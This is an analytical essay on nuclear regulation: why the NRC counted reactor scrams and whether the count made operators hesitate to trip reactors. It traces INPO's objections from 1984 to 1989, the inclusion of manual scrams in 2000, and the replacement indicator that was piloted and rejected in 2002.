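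The industry's record offers some evidence that the regularity has held. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* reports that every INPO and NRC indicator improved over twenty years, while the risk that NRC models calculate for a range of representative plants fell by a factor of 3 to 7. These trends are not fully independent, because the models take scram frequency as an input, so fewer scrams lower the calculated risk whatever the reason for the decline. But NEI also attributes the fall to more reliable equipment, which hesitation in the control room could not produce. Most of the improvement is probably real, though a few crews may still have waited too long.

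Campbell's law is closer to the critics' complaint. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His examples include police departments judged by the proportion of crimes they solve, where officers failed to record some complaints. The station whose staff stopped filing work requests fits this pattern closely.

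A scram is much harder to leave out of the records than a complaint or a leaking valve, because the whole plant stops generating and the NRC learns of it. This protects the count from false reporting, but the count can still distort how the plant is run, which is the other effect Campbell's law predicts. A company that cannot easily change how scrams are recorded can lower the count only by having fewer of them, either by running the plant better or by tripping it less readily.

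Why might a company encourage this without wishing to? Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supply a mechanism that requires no dishonesty. In their model, an employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several things, and can observe each only through an imperfect signal. With two tasks and pay that rises in a straight line with the signals, the wage is

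w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β,

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, α₁ and α₂ are the rates of reward, and β is a fixed amount. The worker chooses how much attention to give each task so as to make expected pay as large as possible after allowing for the effort and the risk. In the case that Holmstrom and Milgrom study most closely, the cost of effort depends only on the total attention the worker gives, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the other. They give the example of teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because no test measures them. If the employer has no usable measure of the second task, it may do best to set α₁ at zero as well and pay a fixed wage, even though it could measure the first task perfectly well.

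A shift supervisor has to keep the reactor running without needless scrams, and also has to shut it down when in doubt. Scrams are easy to count, but good judgement in doubtful cases is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents that early trips prevented. The paper's general result is that rewarding one activity becomes less desirable as other activities that compete for the same person's attention become harder to measure. For scrams, this is an argument against letting the count affect how crews are judged or rewarded, even if the count is accurate and most of the scrams it records were avoidable.

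The fit isn't exact. Tripping a reactor takes a moment, not months of attention. Operators also have strong reasons of their own to avoid an accident, while a teacher's own reasons to foster curiosity may be weaker. Few supervisors, if any, have wages that vary directly with scrams, although incentives other than formal pay could also serve as α₁. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) stresses how extensively firms rely on instruments other than money. A manager's questions on the morning after a trip could have an effect similar to that of pay.

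Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can strengthen the incentive for a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. They also find that it helps to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. INPO's practice of discussing scram figures with executives and keeping the figures from operators resembles this division of tasks, but it works only as long as the executives also keep the figures from operators.

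### The cost of lost electricity

A serious objection to this argument is that a trip already costs the owner days of electricity sales. If that loss (C) is far larger than any penalty attached to the indicator (m), a crew willing to accept the loss will not be deterred by the penalty.

The available figures make the objection look strong. NukeWorker calculates that over the last five years, American reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to 95% power after a scram. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that produced nothing for 11 days would lose 264,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $10.6 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, $7.9 million at $30, or $15.8 million at $60. These are overestimates, because the reactor sells some power while it returns to full output. A conservative trip over a false reading should also cost less than the average scram, which may involve broken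 equipment. But even two days offline would cost about $1.9 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

If m were just the roughly $30,000 cost of a supplemental inspection, the count would raise the threshold in the worked example from 1.0% to about 1.003%. The threshold would reach 1.5% only if avoiding one more counted scram were worth half the cost of the outage to the owner, or about $5 million for an outage of average length. An owner might conceivably care that much about reputation when the next scram will turn the indicator white, but it is hard to believe that an owner would care that much about the first scram in a quiet year.

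Few reactors are close to the threshold at any one time, either. NukeWorker's figures average 41 scrams a year over the last five full years, or fewer than one every two years for each of the 95 reactors now operating. If scrams occurred at random, only about one reactor in a hundred would have three or more in a given year. Scrams probably cluster at plants with persistent faults, which would raise that number somewhat, but the case with m = 40 must still be uncommon.

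The comparison was less one-sided when the critics first made their argument. A troubled plant then risked being put on the Watch List, which could cost it $250 million to $500 million. If one more scram raised the chance of listing by two percentage points, its expected cost was $5 million to $10 million, about as much as an average outage costs today. The two points are a guess, but they show how the count could have mattered a lot to executives in 1989 and much less today.

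The alternative to a trip is often a slower shutdown, whereas the objection also assumes that the plant would keep generating. Suppose a crew finds a fault that will force the reactor offline for repairs in any case. The crew can trip the reactor at once, or lower power over six hours to 35% and then trip it under the normal shutdown procedure. The repairs and restart take much the same time either way, so most of the $10.6 million does not affect the choice. The slow shutdown saves only the sales from those six hours, about 4,000 megawatt-hours if power falls evenly, or $160,000. The immediate trip adds to the scram rate, while the slow shutdown adds only to the more lenient count of power changes. At a plant close to the scram threshold, the owner's investigation and an NRC inspection could plausibly add a penalty of $80,000, half the extra sales lost by tripping at once. But the slow shutdown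 keeps the reactor running for six more hours with a fault that may be worse than the crew thinks.

When the choice is between tripping the reactor and continuing to run it, however, lost generation discourages a trip much more than the count does. A supervisor who hesitates because a trip will cost the company $10 million would still hesitate if the NRC left manual scrams out of the indicator altogether.

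## Who first raised the alarm, and how did the NRC answer?

Pate, INPO's president, warned the NRC in July 1985 that its interest in scram counts might make operators reluctant to trip a reactor. He and his colleagues repeated the warning until the autumn of 1989, when the NRC answered in full. Taylor attached the main letters to the paper he wrote for the commissioners that October. INPO was arguing for safety in the control room, but it was also defending a tool it had built for the industry's managers. The letters are easier to judge if these two aims are considered separately.

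### A tool for managers

The idea of scoring reactors came from inside the industry. In May 1980, Pat Haggerty, who had served on the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, spoke at INPO's first workshop for chief executives. He told them that in their place he would not be satisfied without "an adequate, quantitative measure" of the industry's progress. INPO circulated a guide to monitoring performance in 1983 and had six overall indicators by the end of 1984 and ten a year later.

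According to INPO, NRC officials took up the idea of performance indicators in 1984. That September, the NRC's R. C. DeYoung proposed that plant owners track indicators instead of describing their quality assurance programmes to the agency. He expected the indicators to show which plants were above or below the industry average and to give the NRC an objective measure of how well utilities managed their reactors. He cited as an example a utility that had followed INPO's guide.

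Two years later an NRC task group tested 17 possible indicators on 50 plants and picked eight. An INPO employee who attended one of its meetings reported that the NRC was making "a massive effort to reinvent" the wheel. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (1989), the staff then dropped the maintenance backlog indicator after industry comments, and the commissioners removed an index of enforcement actions. The NRC kept the scram indicator, which counted only unplanned automatic scrams and had the same definition as INPO's.

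INPO therefore did not object to the definition, but it did object to the NRC having such an indicator at all. It also objected to the scram figures that NRC staff cited elsewhere, some of which did include manual scrams.

### From a disputed figure to a warning

Pate's first letter about scrams, dated 16 July 1984, disputed an NRC statistic and did not mention hesitant operators. He had learned that a senior NRC official had told the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety that plants averaged 6.5 scrams in 1983, up from 5.5 a year in 1980–1982. INPO had just reported a decrease. Pate's staff concluded that the NRC's 1983 figure came from daily telephone reports, which included manual trips, scrams during start-up tests and other signals from the protection system, while the earlier average covered only automatic scrams. Without the extra events, he wrote, the 1983 figure agreed with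 INPO's. He complained of damage to INPO's credibility and asked the NRC to correct the record. At this stage INPO objected to mixing manual and automatic scrams because it produced a wrong trend that made the industry look bad.

The safety argument came a year later, on 10 July 1985, when Pate told William Dircks, who then ran the NRC's staff, that NRC pressure to reduce scrams was growing. He dated this partly to early 1984, when Dennis Wilkinson, INPO's first president, had written to the industry about unnecessary scrams and sent the NRC a copy. INPO had therefore helped start the pressure it was now complaining about. Pate called it "a delicate matter" to remove unnecessary scrams without ever losing a necessary one, and wrote that the industry "cannot afford to have any operator feel concern" about a scram he thinks is warranted. He still wanted the NRC's senior officials to encourage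 progress, but in general terms and across a wide range of indicators.

In February 1986 a utility's chief executive told INPO about a meeting with the head of an NRC regional office. According to the executive, the official was tracking plants on fourteen criteria, and certain plants in his region could expect no additional inspections unless their scrams or personnel errors increased. If this second-hand account is accurate, an increase in scrams could already lead to more inspections before the NRC had any formal indicator.

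Pate took his case to the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, on 5 November 1986. He now objected that pressure over scrams and forced outages would send the wrong message to middle managers and plant workers, that utilities would manage the indicators instead of the plant, and that a second set of figures would distract utilities from the industry's own goals. He asked the commissioners not to adopt separate indicators for formal regulation and offered them INPO's figures for each plant. Two days later, staff presented their plan to the commissioners, who approved it by the end of the year.

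The following May, Zech told INPO that he saw the indicators as "a tool in regulation" that could trigger inspections. Pate replied the next day that the safest course was for the NRC not to track the industry's indicators. Since the agency seemed determined to go ahead, he proposed a working agreement that would limit duplication, protect managers' authority, and reduce the chance that plant staff would make an unsafe decision to avoid a scram or an outage. The two sides negotiated but never agreed on a text.

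In February 1988 the NRC issued guidance to its employees in Announcement No. 30. It reserved the indicators for senior managers, ruled out regulatory action based on the indicators alone, and told staff not to cite indicator results when rating a plant in its periodic assessment. INPO thought the guidance should have recognised how easily scram and outage figures put pressure on plant staff. The last paragraph also left a loophole by allowing assessors to go on using plant data as before, so an assessor could discuss a plant's scrams at length without citing the indicator programme.

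Senior officials at the NRC seemed to share INPO's view of precaution. In a memo on a meeting with INPO on 15 August 1988, the NRC (1988) recorded its agreement not to overemphasise the indicators. The two sides also discussed a recent voluntary shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia. The NRC's representatives called it prudent and did not want to discourage other plants from doing the same. INPO was concerned about whether plant staff heard the same message from the rest of the agency.

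Three days after the meeting, Terence Sullivan, a vice president of INPO, sent a letter commenting on a draft NRC study of scram reduction. He warned that trying to reduce scrams to zero could lead to a dangerous decision, "particularly when manual scrams are included", and asked the NRC to remove manual scrams from the study. His letter is the first of these to identify including manual scrams as a safety problem.

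### The letter of September 1989

Pate brought these complaints together in his longest letter, nine pages sent to Taylor on 8 September 1989. He argued that NRC staff kept drawing attention to scrams, that plant workers would come to see every scram as a mark against them, and that one day somebody would fail to scram a reactor when it was necessary to prevent core damage. In his view, publishing data on manual scrams made this worse because it drew attention to a decision that an operator makes personally.

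The review found that 37 of 61 assessments mentioned automatic scrams, which supports the first step of this argument. INPO counted mentions, so the total includes praise and plain reporting as well as demands for fewer scrams. But praise can also put pressure on a plant. One assessor commended an owner for its effective scram-reduction programme, and another treated one scram, down from ten over the two previous periods combined, as a significant improvement. An owner who read either would have concluded that the NRC was tracking scrams as a measure of performance.

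Pate had much less evidence for the later steps. He noted that NRC assessments had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants where operators had been slow to trip since early 1988, though he could not tie the delays directly to the agency. This overlap is weak evidence because assessors mentioned scrams in about 60% of all the reports INPO reviewed, so one would expect such remarks at most of the plants with slow trips even if the remarks had no effect.

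Pate also compared the NRC with the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires certain equipment to be working before an airliner departs but otherwise leaves the decision to the airline and the captain. He wrote that it was as unwise for the NRC to press a plant to avoid a scram as for the FAA to press a pilot to "go", or for NASA to press its middle managers to "launch". Readers in 1989 would have thought of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost three years earlier after managers overrode engineers' doubts about launching.

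Pate quoted Jerome Lederer, NASA's director of safety during the Apollo programme, who had criticised a government order that airlines report certain departures from schedule. Lederer thought the order would put pressure on pilots. He said many early US air mail pilots had died because the Post Office, which had to prove to Congress that air mail was reliable, pressed them to fly. Lederer was not a wholly independent witness, since he had spent six years on INPO's Advisory Council. Pate also quoted John Ahearne, a former NRC commissioner, who thought performance incentives were basically sound but would not want to fly with airlines whose regulator rewarded them for hours in the air.

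These comparisons suit some indicators better than others. A regulator who presses a plant for high output or few forced outages resembles the Post Office, which wanted its mail delivered. But the NRC had a safety reason for counting scrams, because each one places demands on equipment and people, whereas an airliner that stays at the gate is in very little danger. A scram is more like a mid-air diversion, which carries some risk. An airline with many diversions probably has a maintenance problem, but nobody would want a captain to continue to the destination just to improve the statistics.

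Pate had a firmer example from maintenance, the station whose staff had held back work requests. He also objected to an indicator that the NRC was developing from a database of equipment failures that utilities reported voluntarily. He argued that the plants that reported most conscientiously would look worst, and that the NRC might end up with poorer data.

### What INPO stood to gain

INPO had its own reasons for wanting the NRC to leave indicators alone. On 21 May 1987, a week after his letter about working agreements, Pate had written to Zech again to warn that utilities would become "less receptive and less aggressive" in responding to INPO's future initiatives if the NRC moved into areas where INPO had taken the lead. INPO had no legal power over its members and depended on their cooperation. It had earlier offered the NRC plant data on the condition that the NRC would not let the indicators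 become "regulatory tools". Each manual scram that the NRC left out of its published totals also made the industry's record look better.

None of this refutes the safety argument, and INPO did follow its own advice on manual scrams. But INPO also put pressure on its members. They had set goals for automatic scrams at its request, and in June 1988 it told chief executives that progress on scrams, thermal efficiency and radioactive waste was saving the industry an estimated $900 million a year. Pate answered that a plant's managers could keep such goals in perspective for their crews, while the NRC's use of the figures undercut them. That is a fair objection to inspectors who talk to crews about scram counts, but a weaker one to a quarterly report for senior officials.

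Pate also argued that the NRC's attention was unnecessary, because automatic scrams per unit had fallen by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988, and the improvement was clear before the NRC had an indicator. The exact factor is doubtful. INPO had projected 2.3 scrams per unit for 1988, so a factor of 3.5 implies about eight in 1980, which is hard to reconcile with the 1980–1982 average of 5.5 that Pate quoted in 1984. INPO had presumably changed its data or its definitions. Even measured from 5.5, the number had more than halved, and much of the fall must have come before the NRC issued its first quarterly indicator report in February 1987. This supports Pate's claim that the industry could improve without a regulatory indicator. However, the figures exclude manual trips, so they cannot show whether the industry's goals affected them.

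### The NRC's reply

Commissioner Thomas Roberts asked the staff what they thought of INPO's complaint. Taylor denied any widespread misuse, but in his paper of 13 October he promised clearer guidance because so many organisations were now using indicators and might misread them. The NRC formally answered each of Pate's six requests on 27 October (NRC, 1989).

| INPO's request | The NRC's answer |
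|---|---|
| Adopt the ten indicators that the industry had agreed internationally, and drop similar ones with different definitions | No, because the NRC needed indicators for safety alone. It would consider individual indicators from the set |
| Stop emphasising scrams, and stop tracking and publishing manual ones | Manual scrams would stay out of the formal indicator, but the NRC would go on tracking them |
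| Stop using other indicators in ways that lead utilities to manage the numbers | The NRC denied doing this |
| Stop developing maintenance indicators | No, because the commissioners had ordered faster work on them |
| Strengthen the staff guidance and remove all references to indicators from plant assessments | The NRC would revise the guidance, but could not discuss operations without words such as "scram" |
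| Urge state regulators to follow the same principles, and use federal authority to discourage misuse | The NRC shared the concern but had limited power over the states |

The two sides disagreed less about manual scrams than their letters suggest. The NRC explained that it left manual scrams out of its indicator programme "in order not to create a hesitancy to scram", so it accepted that counting them might deter operators. In 2000, however, the agency began to count manual scrams in the Reactor Oversight Process, and the industry later campaigned to reverse the change.

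In 1989, the NRC refused to stop collecting the figures. It wanted to know whether changes to equipment such as feedwater systems were working, and a manual scram could reveal a fault that nobody had noticed. Its example was Unit 1 of the Salem plant, where operators tripped the reactor manually on 25 February 1983 because the water level in a steam generator was low. Investigators then discovered that the automatic system had failed to scram the reactor. They also found that it had failed three days earlier, when operators had also tripped the reactor manually and the plant's review had missed the failure. If the NRC had looked only at automatic scrams, it would have been less likely to learn that the automatic system did not work.

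In reviewing these events, the agency also looked for operators who had been slow to trip the reactor. This is a problem for INPO's request, since anyone investigating whether crews hesitate would need the same records. Pate had asked the NRC to stop tracking the events as well as publishing totals, so INPO could not consistently answer that the NRC might still study each event privately.

A third reason was that plants could improve an automatic-only indicator by tripping manually just before the automatic system acted. The number of disturbances would then stay the same or rise while the indicator fell. The NRC had seen only one possible case of this.

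The NRC quoted INPO's research to show that even needless scrams mattered. INPO had found that 22% of automatic scrams in 1984 and 1985 began within the reactor protection system, or about one per reactor each year, and had warned that any of them "can lead to a serious event". The NRC had identified 43 such scrams since 1984 in which an equipment failure or a mistake complicated the recovery. The industry also seemed to be emphasising scrams without the NRC's prompting. The NRC pointed out that an industry journal had just run a cover article called "Stopping Scrams", about a plant whose scram-reduction programme had won an award from the American Nuclear Society.

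The weakest part of the reply is the claim that the NRC knew of "no instance" in which its use of indicators had led a plant to act unsafely. A supervisor who waits too long to trip the reactor is unlikely to write in the log that he was thinking of the scram count, so the NRC could easily have missed such a case. The NRC asked INPO to report any such cases it knew of, and said utility managers were responsible for not putting undue pressure on their staff over anyone's indicators.

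The NRC was more forthcoming about maintenance. It called the station's response in Pate's example inappropriate, but said its staff had rejected the repair backlog as an industry-wide indicator partly because they foresaw this kind of reaction. The staff had also examined the maintenance measures that utilities were trying out under INPO's coordination, and found that plants were already manipulating them, especially where there were goals and comparisons between plants. This is better evidence than Pate's single unnamed station. It confirms his point that people adjust their behaviour to improve a number, but it also shows that they did so in a scheme the industry ran itself.

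The promised guidance appeared on 28 November 1989 as the NRC's *Revised Guidance on the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989).

### When the states attached money

INPO's sixth request concerned the state commissions, which could tie financial incentives to the same figures. In May 1987 the NRC's chairman had told New York's Public Service Commission that he had no objection in principle to financial incentives for better plant performance, though there was little experience to suggest they worked. In its 1989 reply the NRC explained that federal law overrides state economic regulation only where the two actually conflict. A state could therefore use published plant data when setting electricity prices, and INPO was free to take its objections to the states directly.

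Within weeks, Boston Edison, the owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, agreed to such a scheme. It had asked for an 8.4% rate increase after a shutdown of nearly three years, but settled for making part of its income depend on Pilgrim's performance. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Ratepayers Get a Break* quoted Alan Nogee, an analyst for a consumer group that had helped negotiate the settlement, as saying that 45 plants in 17 states already had some kind of performance incentive. The new element was a reward or penalty for safety compared with other plants.

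Martin, Baker and Olson (1991), in *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators*, report that Boston Edison could gain up to $300,000 or lose up to $600,000 a year on each of five indicators. One was automatic scrams, measured against the NRC's average. Another was the maintenance backlog, measured against INPO's average, even though INPO had warned against this kind of scheme and the NRC had just described how plants manipulated such figures.

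A conservative manual trip would not have counted against Boston Edison on the scram indicator, but the lost output might have cost the company money. It also had to pay $1 million for each percentage point by which Pilgrim's annual output fell below 60% of capacity, and gained $1 million for each point above 76%, up to $15 million. One point is about 3.7 days at full power, so below 60% or above 76%, each day offline could cost the company roughly $270,000 on top of lost sales. Three such days would cost more than the largest penalty on the scram indicator. Between 60% and 76%, a short outage would not change the output adjustment.

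The NRC's commissioners responded to state incentive schemes in general with their 1991 policy statement. Chilk recorded in October 1990 that their chairman, Kenneth Carr, thought the statement unnecessary but agreed to publish the draft for comment. The draft drew 37 responses. Several utilities asked the NRC to prevent its assessment scores and other indicators from being used to set financial penalties. Most of the state commissions that replied said sensible incentives did not harm safety.

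In the final version, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, the commissioners kept the draft's warning about owners who work to improve their scores. Pate had made much the same argument against the NRC, though the agency attached no direct payment to its own figures. The commissioners advised the states to leave a reasonably broad band of performance with neither reward nor penalty, and suggested averaging output over three or four years so that a single shutdown would matter less. They did not forbid any scheme, but they asked owners to report new ones and any resulting rewards and penalties.

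## Why did the NRC decide to keep counting manual scrams?

On 13 March 2000, twenty days before the Reactor Oversight Process was due to start, NEI wrote to the NRC asking it to leave manual scrams out of the new scram indicator, arguing that counting them would give operators a reason not to trip a reactor. In 1989, the NRC had excluded manual scrams from its indicator programme because of a similar concern that counting them would make operators hesitate. This time, it included them when the process started. It then worked with the industry on a replacement indicator, tested it for six months, and rejected it in March 2002.

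### A late objection

The letter reached the commissioners while they were voting on whether to approve the whole oversight process for every reactor. Travers, who ran the NRC's staff, had requested that approval in February in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000). His staff had just finished a separate pilot of the full process. All five commissioners approved, and they explained their views on manual scrams in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000).

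The chairman, Richard Meserve, was concerned by NEI's objection but did not want to revise an indicator just before the start. He noted that NEI's representative had not mentioned it at a public meeting a few days earlier. He understood that plant owners and others had discussed the issue at length while designing the indicators, and had not thought that the count would meaningfully discourage operators from manual scrams. Owners now seemed to disagree about whether the problem was real. Meserve added that the thresholds would be hard to adjust so late, and asked the staff for a quick review instead.

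The thresholds made it difficult to stop counting manual scrams. In the 1998–1999 figures attached to Spector's minutes, 67 of 178 scrams were manual, so an indicator without them would have counted over a third fewer events. Lowering the green/white threshold of 3.0 in the same proportion gives about 1.9. A reactor with 8,000 critical hours would then turn white at its third automatic scram, instead of its fourth scram of either kind. This conversion is only rough, because the NRC had set the threshold from the records of individual plants and would have had to return to those records to set a new one.

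Commissioner Merrifield was less sympathetic to NEI. He had raised manual scrams at a commission meeting about a year before. Representatives of the NRC staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists had all agreed that manual and automatic scrams carry the same risk, and none of them had worried about unintended consequences. He had also asked many plant managers during his visits and heard no such worry, so the letter surprised him. He concluded that the issue was not important enough to safety to need settling immediately. He also thought that bypassing the NRC's formal procedure for changing indicators would damage public confidence.

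Merrifield's conversations are some evidence that the concern was not widespread. But he had asked managers, and the fear was that operators would hesitate because of what their managers wanted. A manager who unintentionally pressured crews would probably not have known there was anything to report.

The point about equal risk supports including manual scrams in a measure of how often plants suffer upsets, but it does not show that an operator will make the same decision whether or not the trip counts.

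Commissioner Diaz came closest to NEI's position. He had argued for several years that the NRC should not restrict operators' safety actions merely by counting manual scrams, and he wanted it to focus on what had led the operator to trip the reactor. But he backed Merrifield's plan to start with manual scrams in the count, and asked the staff to make clear to owners that, with or without indicators, "theirs is the responsibility for safety actions". The other two commissioners, Dicus and McGaffigan, also supported starting with the existing indicator and reviewing it afterwards. None of the five mentioned the NRC's 1989 reasoning.

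Owners may have disagreed about how much the count mattered in practice, but on 19 May the heads of NEI, INPO and WANO wrote jointly to NRC chairman Meserve about manual scrams. WANO's chairman was by then Zack Pate, who had led INPO's campaign against the NRC's scram figures in the 1980s. The NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008), a catalogue entry for the correspondence, dates the agency's six-page reply to 22 June.

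### Removing the word "manual"

Senior NRC and industry managers had already met in late March, and NEI had agreed to propose an alternative. The industry's task force looked for a definition that would cover rapid shutdowns caused by problems at the plant, whether started manually or automatically, so that the indicator would not have to mention manual scrams. It tried this instead of the obvious alternative, an automatic-only indicator like the one the NRC had used before.

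The definition went through three main versions. The first is in Spector's minutes for April, the second is in the papers attached to Spector's (2000) *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000*, and the third is in the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), which announced the pilot test.

| Version | Name of the indicator | Time limit for the shutdown | When the clock starts |
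|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2000 | Unplanned plant shutdowns | 30 minutes | When someone identifies the problem |
| 13 June 2000 | Conditions requiring rapid reactor shutdowns | 15 minutes | When conditions that require a rapid shutdown begin |
| 31 October 2000 | Unplanned reactor shutdowns | 15 minutes | When the shutdown itself begins |

When the clock starts matters more than how long the limit is. Suppose a pump begins to fail at 10:00, and the crew notices at once, spends 20 minutes trying to save it, and then trips the reactor. The April version would count this trip, but not if the crew had waited 31 minutes. The June version, read literally, would not count even the 20-minute trip, unless some reading had approached a setpoint in the meantime and restarted the clock. Both drafts could therefore have rewarded the delay that NEI wanted to prevent.

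The October version removed this flaw. A scram takes seconds, so it finishes within 15 minutes of starting, no matter how long the crew waits before tripping the reactor.

Under this final definition, an unplanned reactor shutdown was any unplanned addition of negative reactivity that took a critical reactor to a shutdown mode within 15 minutes, in response to "off-normal conditions or events". The definition covered such shutdowns by any means, including scrams and the fast addition of boron, a neutron absorber, to the cooling water. The NRC's examples of off-normal conditions included turbine trips, loss of feedwater, dropped control rods, and any unplanned shutdown that a crew made under an emergency, abnormal or alarm-response procedure. Tests and normal shutdowns stayed out of the count, much as before. The formula was the same, and the NRC expected to keep the same thresholds.

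When a crew trips the reactor early because feedwater is faltering, the old indicator counts the trip as a manual scram, and the new one would have counted it as a shutdown in response to an off-normal condition. If operators hesitate because each counted event brings the plant closer to white, they would have had the same reason to hesitate under the new definition. The penalty m in the earlier decision model is therefore unchanged.

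The new wording might still have helped if the problem was the message that the old wording sent. According to the NRC's notice, critics argued that including manual scrams could "send the wrong message" to managers and operators. Pate had made a similar point in 1989. An indicator of shutdowns caused by plant conditions directs attention to the pump or the turbine rather than the operator's decision. Supervisors might have found that easier to accept, but the arithmetic was the same, and they would have learned quickly that tripping the reactor still affected the indicator.

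### Could the 15-minute limit reward a slower shutdown?

The wording of the piloted indicator seems to let a crew avoid a count by delaying a trip. This is an inference, because the NRC did not discuss the possibility in its accounts of the pilot. For example, a crew might follow an abnormal procedure that lowers power by 4% a minute for 16 minutes and then trips the reactor at 36%. On a plain reading, this shutdown would not count because it took more than 15 minutes, although an immediate trip would have counted. The crew would have kept the number down by running a faulty reactor for an extra 16 minutes. The old indicator would count this trip because the crew was not following a normal shutdown procedure.

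However, a note in the new definition includes events in which the reactor protection system acts on a critical reactor, except as part of a pre-planned sequence. A manual trip would ordinarily be such an event, so the trip in this example may count despite the time limit. If so, the limit would exclude only slow shutdowns completed without a trip, which the old indicator already excludes. The definition was at least unclear on this point, and a plant one event away from white would have had reason to argue that the trip did not count.

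NRC staff were worried at the time about a similar limit, the 72-hour cut-off in the indicator for unplanned power changes. An industry paper attached to Spector's June minutes records the NRC's concern that a plant might try to tolerate a problem until the 72 hours had passed. The NRC had asked the industry to consider counting all power changes instead, with a higher threshold to compensate.

The industry answered with data from about half of its reactors for 1996 to 1998. Over the three years, pressurized water reactors had averaged about 12 power changes of more than 20%, and boiling water reactors about 28. The gap was mostly due to differences in design and routine testing. The industry recommended keeping the 72-hour rule, arguing that there was "no firm evidence" that plants were managing the indicator. It was asking for better evidence than its task force had offered in April about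 manual scrams, when the draft paper described a possibility and cited no cases.

A year later, the Initial Implementation Evaluation Panel (2001), which the NRC convened to review the first year of the oversight process, reported that agency staff had noticed some owners altering normal operating and maintenance practices solely to avoid conditions that might push an indicator over its threshold. The panel suggested, for example, that an owner might put off needed repairs for 72 hours so that the power reduction would not count.

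The panel traced the problem to indicators that measure "both desirable actions and performance issues" and gave it high priority. A count of manual scrams fits that description, although the panel's examples came from other indicators. The panel knew of no case in which an indicator had led an owner to act unsafely. Most of its members came from regulators and the industry, which one minority view in its report criticised, but it also heard from state officials and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

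These observations show that a time limit could affect how managers schedule work over several days. They are weaker evidence that a 15-minute limit would affect a control room crew, who would have to be thinking about it while dealing with a fault and deciding how to shut the reactor down.

### The six-month pilot

The pilot began in October 2000. The NRC listed 21 reactors at 12 plants as volunteers: FitzPatrick, Salem, Hope Creek, Shearon Harris, Farley, Vogtle, Hatch, Dresden, Prairie Island, Palo Verde, Diablo Canyon and Fort Calhoun. Each continued to report under the old definitions and also reported under the new ones. The pilot also tested a replacement for the indicator then in use for scrams with loss of normal heat removal.

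The NRC had published five criteria in advance. A working group of NRC staff, NEI managers and senior industry representatives applied them, and the NRC reported the results.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences between the old and new counts of events | The same eight scrams under both, but the new definition would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams in 2000 |
| Comparability of the figures on lost heat removal | Two events under the new indicator and none under the old, against about 2.4 expected |
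| Accurate reporting with little need for clarification | Unfavourable |
| Less potential for unintended consequences | Not demonstrated |
| Little change in the work of reporting | No increase, though one of two necessary clarifications might add some |

Taken alone, the first result favours the replacement, because plants reported exactly the same events under both definitions. NRC staff did not rely on it. They reviewed the reports that owners had filed on scrams in 2000, before the pilot, and found 13 scrams, or about 14%, that the new definition would probably have left out. A simple clarification would have included six of them, but the working group could not write an equally simple one for the other seven.

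Eight scrams were too few to tell the definitions apart. If the new definition misses 14% of scrams, it will still count all eight in a random sample about 30% of the time. The pilot would have needed about 20 scrams for a 95% chance of including at least one that the new definition missed, which would have taken 15 months at these plants' scram rate. The staff were right to look at a full year of scrams across the industry, though they had to judge from written reports how plants would have classified each event.

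The results for the second criterion were clearer and favoured the new wording. A study of events from 1987 to 1995 implied that the pilot plants would lose normal heat removal after a scram about 2.4 times in six months. The plants reported two such events under the replacement indicator but neither under the existing one, although both belonged there too. They omitted them because the old guidance was unclear, a problem the working group already knew about. The new guidance specified conditions such as a complete loss of all main feedwater flow or of condenser vacuum.

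The working group fixed this without a new indicator. NEI (2001) included the revised definition in the edition of its guideline that took effect on 1 January 2002. This was the only change to either scram indicator that resulted from the pilot, and it lasted until the complications indicator replaced the older indicator in 2007.

The wording of the replacement indicator was still changing while plants used it. According to the *Reactor Safety Performance Indicator (PI) Issues Workshop Summary* (2001), participants at a public workshop in the last week of March, the week the pilot ended, heard about changes to how the guidance on lost heat removal treated a plant's design features. These changes may not have affected the count of eight scrams, but they are consistent with the working group's view that plants needed further clarification before they could report under the new definitions.

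### The decision of March 2002

In May 2000, NRC staff planned to reach a final decision by 1 May 2001, but the NRC did not announce it until 1 March 2002. It kept the existing scram indicator because the replacement would probably miss some scrams, and fixing this would complicate the rules and require more work from both the agency and the industry. It also found that the replacement would not reduce the potential for unintended consequences and "would likely increase" it. The NRC did not explain how, but the 15-minute limit and disputes over which shutdowns counted are possible reasons.

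The NRC learned about missed scrams by reviewing earlier reports. It could have seen from the replacement indicator's definition that the operator's incentive was unchanged, because the indicator still counted the same early trips. Neither of these main reasons for the decision came from the pilot plants' results.

The criteria also conflicted, because an indicator could help an operator who was reluctant to add to the count only by excluding conservative manual trips, and it would then miss some scrams. NEI's request of March 2000 would have removed more than a third of the scrams recorded in 1998 and 1999, a much worse failure on the NRC's first criterion than losing 13 out of 92. Diaz had suggested a way round this conflict when he asked the staff to look at the causes of manual trips, but the pilot did not test an indicator that treated trips differently by cause.

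The NRC treated all 13 missed scrams as defects in the replacement indicator. It did not describe them when it announced its decision, so it is hard to know how much they should have counted against the replacement. If they were equipment failures that fell outside the indicator's wording, the NRC would have lost useful information. If some were trips that crews made when in doubt, leaving them out was close to what NEI had originally wanted.

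### What the pilot could not test

The pilot compared two ways of classifying events after they happened. The NRC did not measure how long crews took to trip the reactor, ask supervisors whether they had thought about the count, or look for cases where crews should have tripped the reactor but did not.

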